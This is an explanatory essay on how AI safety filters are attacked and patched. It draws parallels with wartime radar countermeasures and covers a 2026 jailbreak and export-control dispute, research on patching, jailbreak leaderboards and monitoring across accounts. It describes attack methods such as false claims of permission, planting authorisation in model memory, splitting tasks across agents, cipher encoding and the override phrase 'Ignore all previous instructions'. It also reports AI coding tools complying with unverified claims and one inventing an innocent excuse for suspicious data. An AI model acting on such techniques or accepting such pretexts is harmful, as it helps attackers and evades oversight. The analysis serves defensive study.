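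The technical part of this explanation makes sense. With a visible fallback, an attacker can see within seconds whether a wording has triggered the filter, and can change one phrase at a time until a request gets through. With a hidden safeguard, the attacker gets an answer either way and has to work out whether it has been made worse. The Allies had a similar problem with the Würzburg's Taunus and Nürnberg devices, which they could not detect from the radar's transmissions. A visible filter needs a wider margin to withstand probing, so Anthropic's reasoning implies that the change would block more harmless requests.

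But hiding a safeguard also hides its mistakes. A researcher whose harmless request triggered it would have received poor code or bad advice, with no reason to suspect a filter. Users could not have reported such errors, and outsiders could not have checked the claim of very few false positives. Secrecy would not have stopped a patient attacker for long either, because anyone could compare Fable 5's answers with another model's. Willison welcomed the reversal but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

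### The export-control order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon found the bypass that led to the withdrawal. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Their report reached the US government within three days of the model's release.

Accounts of what happened next differ. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a digest of press reports, cites a White House official who said that the government had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings. Officials then urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information and did not commit. According to We Got This Covered, a senior official told Politico that the White House had spent hours pleading with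 Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort". But people close to Anthropic said that the White House had given the company 90 minutes to pull the models and had not given details of the threat.

Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, then sent Amodei a letter. The letter placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls for every location outside the United States and for all foreign persons inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Willison (2026) ran a script that kept sending requests to Fable 5, and recorded the cut-off at 9:59 p.m.

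The government's concern was reasonable because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, so anyone who fully bypassed Fable's filters would have Mythos's abilities. According to Coinlive, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made this argument and added that Anthropic had called Mythos a "cyber weapon" and should therefore be responsible for fixing the flaw. Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could get around the filters within days, foreign adversaries could too.

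Anthropic replied the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which described the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model offered to hundreds of millions of people. It said every filter in the industry has such weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all companies would essentially halt new releases.

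This argument depends on Anthropic's broader admission, made at launch and repeated on 30 June, that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. The company also expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. It therefore aimed to keep ordinary jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very expensive to find, and detect successful attacks quickly. To help detect attacks, it kept customers' data for 30 days, although it knew some business customers would dislike this.

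The admission can support either side. If no filter is perfect, a single bypass is a poor reason to withdraw a model. But if a universal jailbreak is likely eventually, a government may reasonably ask whether a filter should be the main barrier between the public and a dangerous capability. Anthropic's answer relies on detecting an attack before anyone can use it widely, and outsiders can't easily check how well that works.

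The government's procedure was harder to defend than its concern. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some AI models may need export restrictions, called for clear rules and consistent standards. Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

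### What the bypass gave access to

The two sides also disagreed about how to judge a bypass. Officials focused on the filter's failure, while Anthropic asked how much a user had gained that was not available elsewhere.

Anthropic's evidence on the second question is fairly strong. The company found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tried to reproduce the exploit demonstration with eight other models and succeeded with all of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released the year before. If these tests are accurate, the reported technique gave an attacker almost nothing new.

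Anthropic had a stake in this result, but an outside expert who read the report reached a similar conclusion. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, had earlier helped renegotiate international export controls on hacking software. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. She argues that the model did ordinary defensive work and that the result should not count as a bypass.

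Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they called models of this class "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They also pointed out that the order did not cover OpenAI's comparable system. The signatories know what such models can do in daily use, but by Moussouris's account they had not read the Amazon report, so their letter is better evidence about the models in general than about this bypass.

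In its first account, on 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only the identification of vulnerabilities. It did not mention the exploit demonstration until its account of 30 June. The classifiers are supposed to block exploit writing as high-risk, so at least one answer got through that Anthropic had meant to stop. This supports the security writer Bruce Schneier's statement in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that people had bypassed the restriction within days. Anthropic's description and Schneier's can both be right, since a filter can fail to block a forbidden answer that is also freely available from a weaker model.

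The Amazon report could not show what someone else might obtain with a better technique. Officials had to decide within hours whether a small leak was a sign of a larger one, and they may not have had Anthropic's comparison with other models. The case for the controls weakened once that comparison was complete.

### The new classifier

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targets the behaviour described in the report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

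A 99% block rate does not mean that 99% of attackers fail, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent, and a hundred blocked requests from one account should attract attention. The figure also measures only how well the classifier blocks the technique in the report, not other approaches that an attacker who knew about the patch might try.

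Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish the size of the increase. Even a small increase would affect many people. For example, if the classifier wrongly flagged an extra 0.1% of coding requests, it would interrupt 1,000 more requests in every million.

Moussouris had predicted on the Monday after the order that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. This was too pessimistic about a fix, since the classifier does block the technique, but seems to have been right about the effect on defenders. In July Moussouris was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

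The patch interrupted programmers more often but, on Anthropic's own evidence, made attacks only slightly harder. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit. The patch may still have helped if the technique would have led to something more dangerous, and it was part of settling the dispute with the government.

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Lutnick confirmed the decision and said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In return, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models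 and their safeguards.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's view is useful evidence because the center belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. However, the phrase is Anthropic's, and the company gave no test results with it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that the department had considered inadequate.

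On 30 June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In July, a tester known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have one but withheld the method, so outsiders can't confirm the claim. It is plausible, though, because the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief test before the launch.

### A severity score for jailbreaks

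Part of the trouble in June was that the government and Anthropic had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

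- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The highest score is for output that significantly speeds up the work of experts and could have severe consequences.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or task the technique works on. One that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models a person needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
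- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or if no patch is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

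Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

By this rule the Amazon technique would probably be CJS-0, since Anthropic found that other models could do everything in the report. An agreed scale might have prevented the shutdown, but only if the government had trusted the comparison, which Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, had carried out itself in June. A credible score would need an independent laboratory that could run the same tests within hours.

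Because the baseline moves, the capability gain from any given jailbreak falls as other companies release stronger models, even if attackers in general have become more dangerous. Each company could then point to its competitors' models as a reason to treat its own jailbreaks as minor. The scale is useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it can't show whether the overall risk is acceptable.

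Someone also has to report a jailbreak before it can be scored. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and announced a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published in August, argues that outside researchers still need effective ways to report their findings to AI companies. One of its authors had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

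In late November 2026 Anthropic still called the scale an early draft on its page, and the company's *Security* announcements from August to 2 December include no finished version. There is no public sign that the government or another AI company has formally adopted it. Anthropic seems to have begun using some of the scale's terms, since its September system card for Fable 5.1 refers to "critical-severity" jailbreaks.

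### Loosening the biology filter

In August Anthropic made a change in the opposite direction. When it launched Fable 5, it had blocked almost all biology requests because its tests suggested the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. The capability gain was therefore much larger than in the Amazon case.

Harmful and useful biology are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, since making one requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A broad filter let the company release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise one. Waiting for the more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

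Users soon mocked the broad filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one user's complaint that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Other users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

Over several weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses of biology in much more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. People could now ask about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work.

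The 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks, including correct ones. If the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks, the new one would cause about 150. If the new version still catches everything it should, at least 850 of the original 1,000 were unnecessary. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for how many such requests the classifier misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from better separating harmful requests from harmless ones and how much from a more lenient threshold.

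Tightening the cybersecurity filter took 18 days from the government's order to the lifting of the controls, while loosening the biology filter took 59 days from the release. This is partly because the cybersecurity problem was more urgent, since it had taken the product off the market, while the biology filter mostly annoyed users. Loosening a filter is also harder than patching it against one reported technique, because a company that wants to allow more biology has to check that none of the newly permitted requests could lead to something dangerous.

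The new filter still blocks most professional requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. These requests now fall back to Claude Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 in that role. Anthropic plans to give approved biologists and drug developers separate access, because the filter has only the text of a request to go on, and that text often doesn't show what the person will do with the answer.

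## Measured effects of patching across many AI filters

Anthropic's June patch for Fable 5 blocked one known technique more than 99% of the time. Patching is much more useful if it also stops attacks the company has not yet seen and makes the next bypass harder to find. Several groups have measured these effects on other filters. Their results range from near-total success to near-total failure, mostly because they tested different attackers against different filters.

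### Patching from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assumed that no filter would withstand every jailbreak and asked how quickly a company could repair one. They showed a filter a few successful examples of each of six known types of jailbreak. Then they attacked the updated filter with new prompts of the same kind and with variants it had not seen. One type, for example, hides the request in a code. The filter's examples used either a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, or the numbers computers use for letters, while the variant used Morse code.

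A handful of examples is too few to train a classifier, so a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each type of attack, aimed at other harmful requests. The most effective method retrained a classifier on these imitations together with harmless requests. With one example of each type, this method cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and that of the variants by 93.6%, averaged over three models. The variants therefore kept 6.4% of their original success rate, 16 times the 0.4% that similar attacks kept.

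Across both sets of attacks, the retrained classifier let through 12% without the imitations and about 1.3% with the full 1,000 per type. The type of filter also mattered. Peng and colleagues had a language model write text-matching rules, which blocked similar attacks well but did much worse on the variants, just as lists of forbidden words miss reworded requests.

The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The researchers had adjusted its threshold to keep refusals steady, so it did not improve simply by blocking more requests. However, they trained and tested it on harmless requests from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, which probably made the result look better. These requests were also easy cases, and when Anthropic later tested a patch on difficult biology questions, false positives clearly increased.

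The 93.6% figure is weak evidence about attackers who respond to the patch, because the researchers chose the variants in advance. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 variants that each worked half the time before the patch. Trying each one once would have produced about 500 successes before the patch and would produce about 32 after it. The attacker can then keep using the variants that still work. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a company patches its filter might design attacks to get around that method.

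A patch also comes too late to stop the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues therefore think that rapid patching is suited to preventing harms that require many exchanges, but is inadequate on its own if a single answer could do serious damage.

### Patches on a commercial model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card*, from July 2026, describes patching on a much larger scale. The company used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best jailbreak it found let GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, solve 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% without any blocking or jailbreak. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks with the same jailbreak.

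The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, then found jailbreaks that search had missed. It tested the system over several rounds, and OpenAI made changes in response to the jailbreaks it reported. In every round, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to fix the specific jailbreaks reported, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

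This is less encouraging than the 93.6% reduction in *Rapid Response*, but the two results don't conflict, because a patch can stop most variants of an attack and still leave some that an expert can find. The system card does not report how closely each round's jailbreaks resembled those from the round before, so it is unclear from it how far OpenAI's patches generalised.

### Prepared attacks and adaptive attackers

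A static test uses attacks prepared in advance, while in an adaptive test the attackers change their method after seeing how the defence responds. Static tests take few resources to run, are repeatable and allow a fair comparison between products, but a company can do well on them by patching the particular attacks they contain. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most had reported near-zero attack success rates.

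The largest recent static comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. They rewrote the published prompts because they expected companies to have patched the exact wording of popular ones but not the methods behind them. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, of which the team tested 1,000 random ones and 500 that an experienced tester had put together.

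A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
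| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Publicly known methods therefore still worked against two of the four companies' flagship models. The counts are probably too low, because the automated grader missed about 24% of the successes that human graders recognised. At that error rate, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, so it would not count as universal.

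The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol seems at odds with the Institute's results, but the two tests differed. The main difference is that the Institute's testers could adapt, while FAR.AI deliberately left out methods that search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the model. FAR.AI also tested the released model, after OpenAI had worked on the reported jailbreaks, so the two teams did not attack exactly the same system. Even for FAR.AI's own combinations, finding none that worked in a random sample of 1,000 only shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% work, which could still be 300,000 of the 100 million.

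FAR.AI also compared two versions of Grok. Expert-chosen combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they produced at least as many on the newer model. FAR.AI could not see what Grok's developer had changed between versions.

### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The best-known evidence that bypasses are becoming harder to find comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. Both tests covered only biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

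The Institute measured how long the expert took to find an attack that made the model comply with a high proportion of requests it had been trained to refuse. The model's answers could still be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's testing, Xander Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

| Model tested | Type of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
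|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two unnamed models | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two, released six months afterwards | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| Unnamed model in Davies's talk | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round |

Part of the 40-fold increase reflects the difference between copying a jailbreak and inventing one. For the earlier model, the expert used a jailbreak that was already public, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else had spent inventing it. The later model required a new one. Making public jailbreaks useless is still a real achievement.

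The Institute also doesn't say that the same company made both models. In Davies's talk, the time needed for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the 40-fold increase could therefore be due to a difference between companies rather than to patching.

In these figures, jailbreaks tend to take longer where companies have invested in defences. The model that took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse took ten minutes for other harms. General capability explains much less of the variation. Using data from a public attack competition, UK AISI found that models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

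The cybersecurity figures show no clear increase. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which adds that OpenAI then updated the safeguards but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI does not give a time for each round, so "within hours" could describe both the first jailbreak and a fourth that took three times as long.

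Attack times could also stay steady while a filter gets stronger, because the attackers improve too. OpenAI notes that testers carry their knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, the Institute's team has developed more sophisticated attacks.

Much of this work is now automated. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using a custom algorithm to send a model thousands of prompts until it complied. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Measurements of an expert's working time exclude the computing cost of such methods and the time spent developing them.

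The testers' access probably shortens the times as well. For GPT-5.6, they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers have none of this access. In earlier tests of biology safeguards, OpenAI also let the Institute switch off individual protections to test the rest one at a time. Outsiders would usually need longer, though they can also work for months and share what they find.

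In Anthropic's bounty programmes, participants also took longer to find a universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier than for the earlier separate classifiers, but this comparison is based on only one successful jailbreak of the exchange classifier.

The evidence shows that some companies have made biological jailbreaks much harder to find, but not that every round of patching makes them harder to find. Even seven hours is only one working day, which would discourage a curious student but not an organised group. The reward for a bypass is also growing. OpenAI assessed its later model GPT-6 Astra as reaching the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, although it strengthened the safeguards to match.

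### Attackers who simply claim permission

Many real attackers don't seem to study filters. In August 2026 the security research group Cisco Talos published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of logs left by people using AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. It reports no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks. Usually the user just claimed to have permission for the work, and the model complied.

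Some operators said they owned the computers they wanted to attack. Others described the task as a hacking contest or part of a bug bounty programme. One operator wanted to email tens of millions of people, and the model at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent". He then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his own website. The file names suggested that the addresses came from other sources, but the model accepted his claim without evidence and invented an innocent explanation for the names.

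A few attackers did plan around refusals. One fraudster stored a claim of authorisation in the model's long-term memory, so it applied to every new session. The makers of a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus split each intrusion among more than a dozen AI agents and described the tasks in neutral language. No agent had the whole plan, and Talos found little or no sign of refusals.

Some refusals held. Several models asked for proof of permission before testing a company's systems. One model resisted further work on a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after building a basic version. When a model refused to help a Spanish-speaking attacker probe apps on the messaging service Telegram, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

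Patching can do little about users who falsely claim to have permission, because a professional security tester would describe the job in the same words. Verifying users' identities addresses this problem more directly. OpenAI, for example, gives vetted security workers broader access through a separate programme.

According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers exposed the logs online by accident, so the sample may lean toward careless people. Talos gives no overall count of attempts or refusals, and anyone who gave up after one refusal would have left little to find. The cases also involve only hacking and fraud, so they don't show that the same simple claims would get past a classifier for biological weapons.

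### Why the results are compatible

These findings are compatible because the attackers differed in skill, effort and access, and faced different filters. Peng and colleagues tested prepared variants against a newly patched filter, so the low success rates they report are believable. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence that fails their test could still take an expert 40 times as long to defeat as an older one.

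A static test is a poor guide to what the Institute's experts could do, but it may be a good guide to the risk from the people in Talos's logs. Someone who only repeats familiar tricks fails if a company has patched them all, even though an expert could find another way in within a day.

The effect of a patch also depends on which filter is patched. FAR.AI points out that an attacker blocked by one company can go to another, as the Telegram attacker did. If two models are equally useful for an attack, the attacker only has to jailbreak the easier one. Increasing the time needed to jailbreak Claude or GPT from hours to weeks would not affect an attacker who could do the same work with a $58 jailbreak of Grok. The increase matters most when the better-protected model can do something that the others cannot.

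A study that isolated the effect of a patch would have equally skilled teams attack the same filter with and without it. The teams would need the same access, no prior knowledge of the filter and enough time to adapt. None of these studies met those conditions. The Institute's rounds with OpenAI came closest, but its testers learned more about the system each time, and the published account does not include the hours they spent.

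## What the radar and AI cases share and where they differ

In both cases, the side doing the detecting kept its old tests when it added new ones. The Würzburg ended up with Nürnberg, Würzlaus and Taunus on one panel, and Anthropic combines refusal training, a probe and a larger classifier. An extra test helps most if it fails under different conditions from the others, which was true of Nürnberg and Würzlaus and largely true of Anthropic's probe and classifier. But when Nasr and colleagues put several detectors around a model, their attacks still got past all of them. Most of those detectors were small language models trained on similar collections of known attacks, so they probably missed the same attacks.

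Every test also has a drawback. The German add-ons shortened the radar's range, and a Doppler notch hides aircraft that fly across the beam. A stricter AI filter blocks more harmless requests. These drawbacks add up. If three filters each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless requests and their mistakes never overlap, together they block 1.5%.

In both cases, the evading side often avoids a test instead of faking what it measures. The Allies responded to Würzlaus with more foil and with Carpet's radio noise, neither of which imitated an aircraft's Doppler shift. The attackers in the Cisco Talos logs mostly just claimed to have permission, and one switched to another model when the first refused.

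| | Radar and chaff | AI safety filters |
|---|---|---|
| What the disguise does | Adds false echoes that hide the aircraft or draw a missile away | Makes a harmful request or answer look harmless |
| Cost of a new test | Shorter range, or aircraft lost in the notch | More harmless requests blocked, more computing |
| Common ways around a test | More foil, radio noise, a turn across the beam | Splitting up the task, claiming permission, using another model |
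| Cost of repeating a method that works | Foil or a transmitter for every aircraft | Almost nothing |
| Time to change the system | Months, for thousands of Würzburgs | Days to weeks |

Chaff works by adding false targets, whereas a jailbreak disguises a harmful request. A radar crew that sees a cloud of foil at least knows that aircraft are nearby, and German controllers used the foil to follow the bomber stream. A successful jailbreak can look like ordinary traffic, so the company may not know that it has happened.

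A jailbreak is also much easier to copy than a radar countermeasure, which an air force has to install on every aircraft. Finding a universal jailbreak took Anthropic's testers tens of hours, but once someone publishes it, anyone can paste it.

### The arms-race comparison in computer security

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) argues that patching language models is an arms race of a kind familiar in computer security. Its main example is memory errors, bugs that let attackers read or change parts of a computer's memory they shouldn't have access to. These bugs make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. Decades of defences for C and C++ failed to stop them, while newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them. The paper concludes that a defender can't stay ahead when attacks take far less effort than defences, and may do better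 to build an environment in which the attack doesn't work.

Coherent radar measured a property that foil lacked, rather than refining the amplitude test. A similar change is harder for language models because anything a user types can act as a command. According to Williams-King and colleagues, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months.

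Their evidence on how much effort attacks take is from before 2025, when bloggers could maintain lists of working jailbreaks for the leading models. Attacking the best-defended models now takes more effort.

Some researchers have tried to leave the arms race by building certified defences for image classifiers, which guarantee that no change smaller than a set size will alter the classifier's answer. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) notes that such a guarantee excludes a whole family of attacks at once. It also warns that the guarantee can create a false sense of security, because it doesn't show that the image hadn't already been tampered with. With a language model, a user can change every word of a request and keep its meaning. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that language models lack even a starting point for such a guarantee,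 because it is hard to set bounds on what an attacker may write.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) gives a reason to discount some of this pessimism. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. In security journals and conferences, there were 189 on attacks and 90 on defences. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to hold against every attacker. Companies also tend to keep their working defences private. The published record therefore probably makes defences look weaker than they are in practice.

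### Features an attacker cannot change cheaply

The Doppler test works because an aircraft has to move. Faking that motion with illuminated chaff requires a transmitter on the aircraft, enough power and a good position, and the deception lasts only a second or two. An AI filter would be much harder to beat if it could also test for something that an attacker couldn't do without.

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues looked for conserved features in malicious PDF files. A feature is conserved if changing it alone would break the attack. For example, a malicious PDF usually needs some object that runs its code. A missing author's name may be a good statistical clue, but only because attackers didn't bother to fill it in, and the attack would still work if they did.

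One detector in the study used 6,087 features, of which only eight were conserved. A program that automatically rewrites malicious files got 84% of them past the original detector. Retraining the detector on simulated attacks that could change any feature reduced this to 38%. Retraining it on simulated attacks that had to leave the eight conserved features unchanged reduced it to 13%.

Relying on conserved features makes evasion harder but not impossible. A detector that used only the eight conserved features stopped the program completely, but it was impractical for ordinary use. At a setting that wrongly flagged 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malicious ones. Attacks designed against conserved features could also defeat detectors that relied on them alone. Doppler radar has similar limits, since it misses aircraft that fly across the beam and engineers can design a jammer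 to fake a Doppler shift.

An AI filter could look for such a feature in a request's wording, in the user's intent, in the harmful content of the answer, or in the account's behaviour across requests.

**Wording** is the easiest of these to change. The best reason to test it is that many people reuse old tricks. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, but they still think detectors are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. An automated search with access to the detectors' scores got past three of four detectors more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. These detectors looked for malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, which is a somewhat different task from blocking dangerous requests. Many of the texts that got through looked so ordinary that a detector could not have flagged them without also flagging far more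 harmless ones.

Prompt filters also have a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no filter that runs much faster than the model can protect every possible model, assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. An attacker can put a harmful request inside one. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and follows the request, while the faster filter can't tell the puzzle from a harmless prompt. The proof constructs an artificial model that behaves this way, so it doesn't show that filters must fail on Claude or GPT. It also doesn't rule out filters that use the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does.

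A company would most like to test a user's **intent**, because someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers can't give up that aim and still be an attacker. Real intentions also leave traces, such as the file names that contradicted a spammer's story in the Talos logs. But a filter can't measure intent directly. It has only what the user writes, and a false explanation is easy to write.

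The harmful content of the answer may be a better thing for a filter to check than the wording of the request, because a person who wants to make a poison needs correct instructions, however innocent the request looks. Disguising the answer also made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions in Anthropic's tests. Illuminated chaff has a similar drawback, although attackers may find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

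Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filtering answers, but it matters less here because it applies when harm is very hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain kinds of customers. Instructions for a nerve agent are easier to recognise.

A more practical problem is that an attacker can get harmful content by combining answers that are each harmless. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, had a weaker open model split hacking exercises into tasks that looked like routine engineering and pass them to the stronger GPT-5.2. The weaker model solved none of the exercises on its own, but it solved 37 to 40% by directing GPT-5.2, which never received the full task. A monitor that checked one conversation at a time caught only about a fifth of these attacks, although it caught nearly all attacks that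 split the work within one conversation.

### Behaviour across accounts

Checking behaviour across one or more accounts could reveal what separate answers accomplish together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who used AI to get remote jobs under false identities. Asking for help with a cover letter or an interview question is harmless, and the company could see the fraud only when it compared many conversations.

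Brown and colleagues built a monitor that automatically groups similar conversations from different accounts and, when a group looks suspicious enough, has a language model examine them together. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it detected 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly interrupted 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor detected 55% at the same false positive rate.

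Six testers then attacked successive versions for two months, using 1,159 user identities. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter an attack across several groups and delay its detection. But the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers kept reusing similar ones from different accounts.

However, a rate of 1.47% is still high. A service with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them. Real traffic also probably contains far fewer than one attack per hundred conversations, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew.

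*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case against relying on account behaviour. Suppose three accounts each ask for one harmless piece of a program. They may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the pieces. If the company can't link the accounts, its records are identical in both cases, so no rule it applies can separate them, just as no threshold for echo strength could separate chaff from aircraft at Hamburg.

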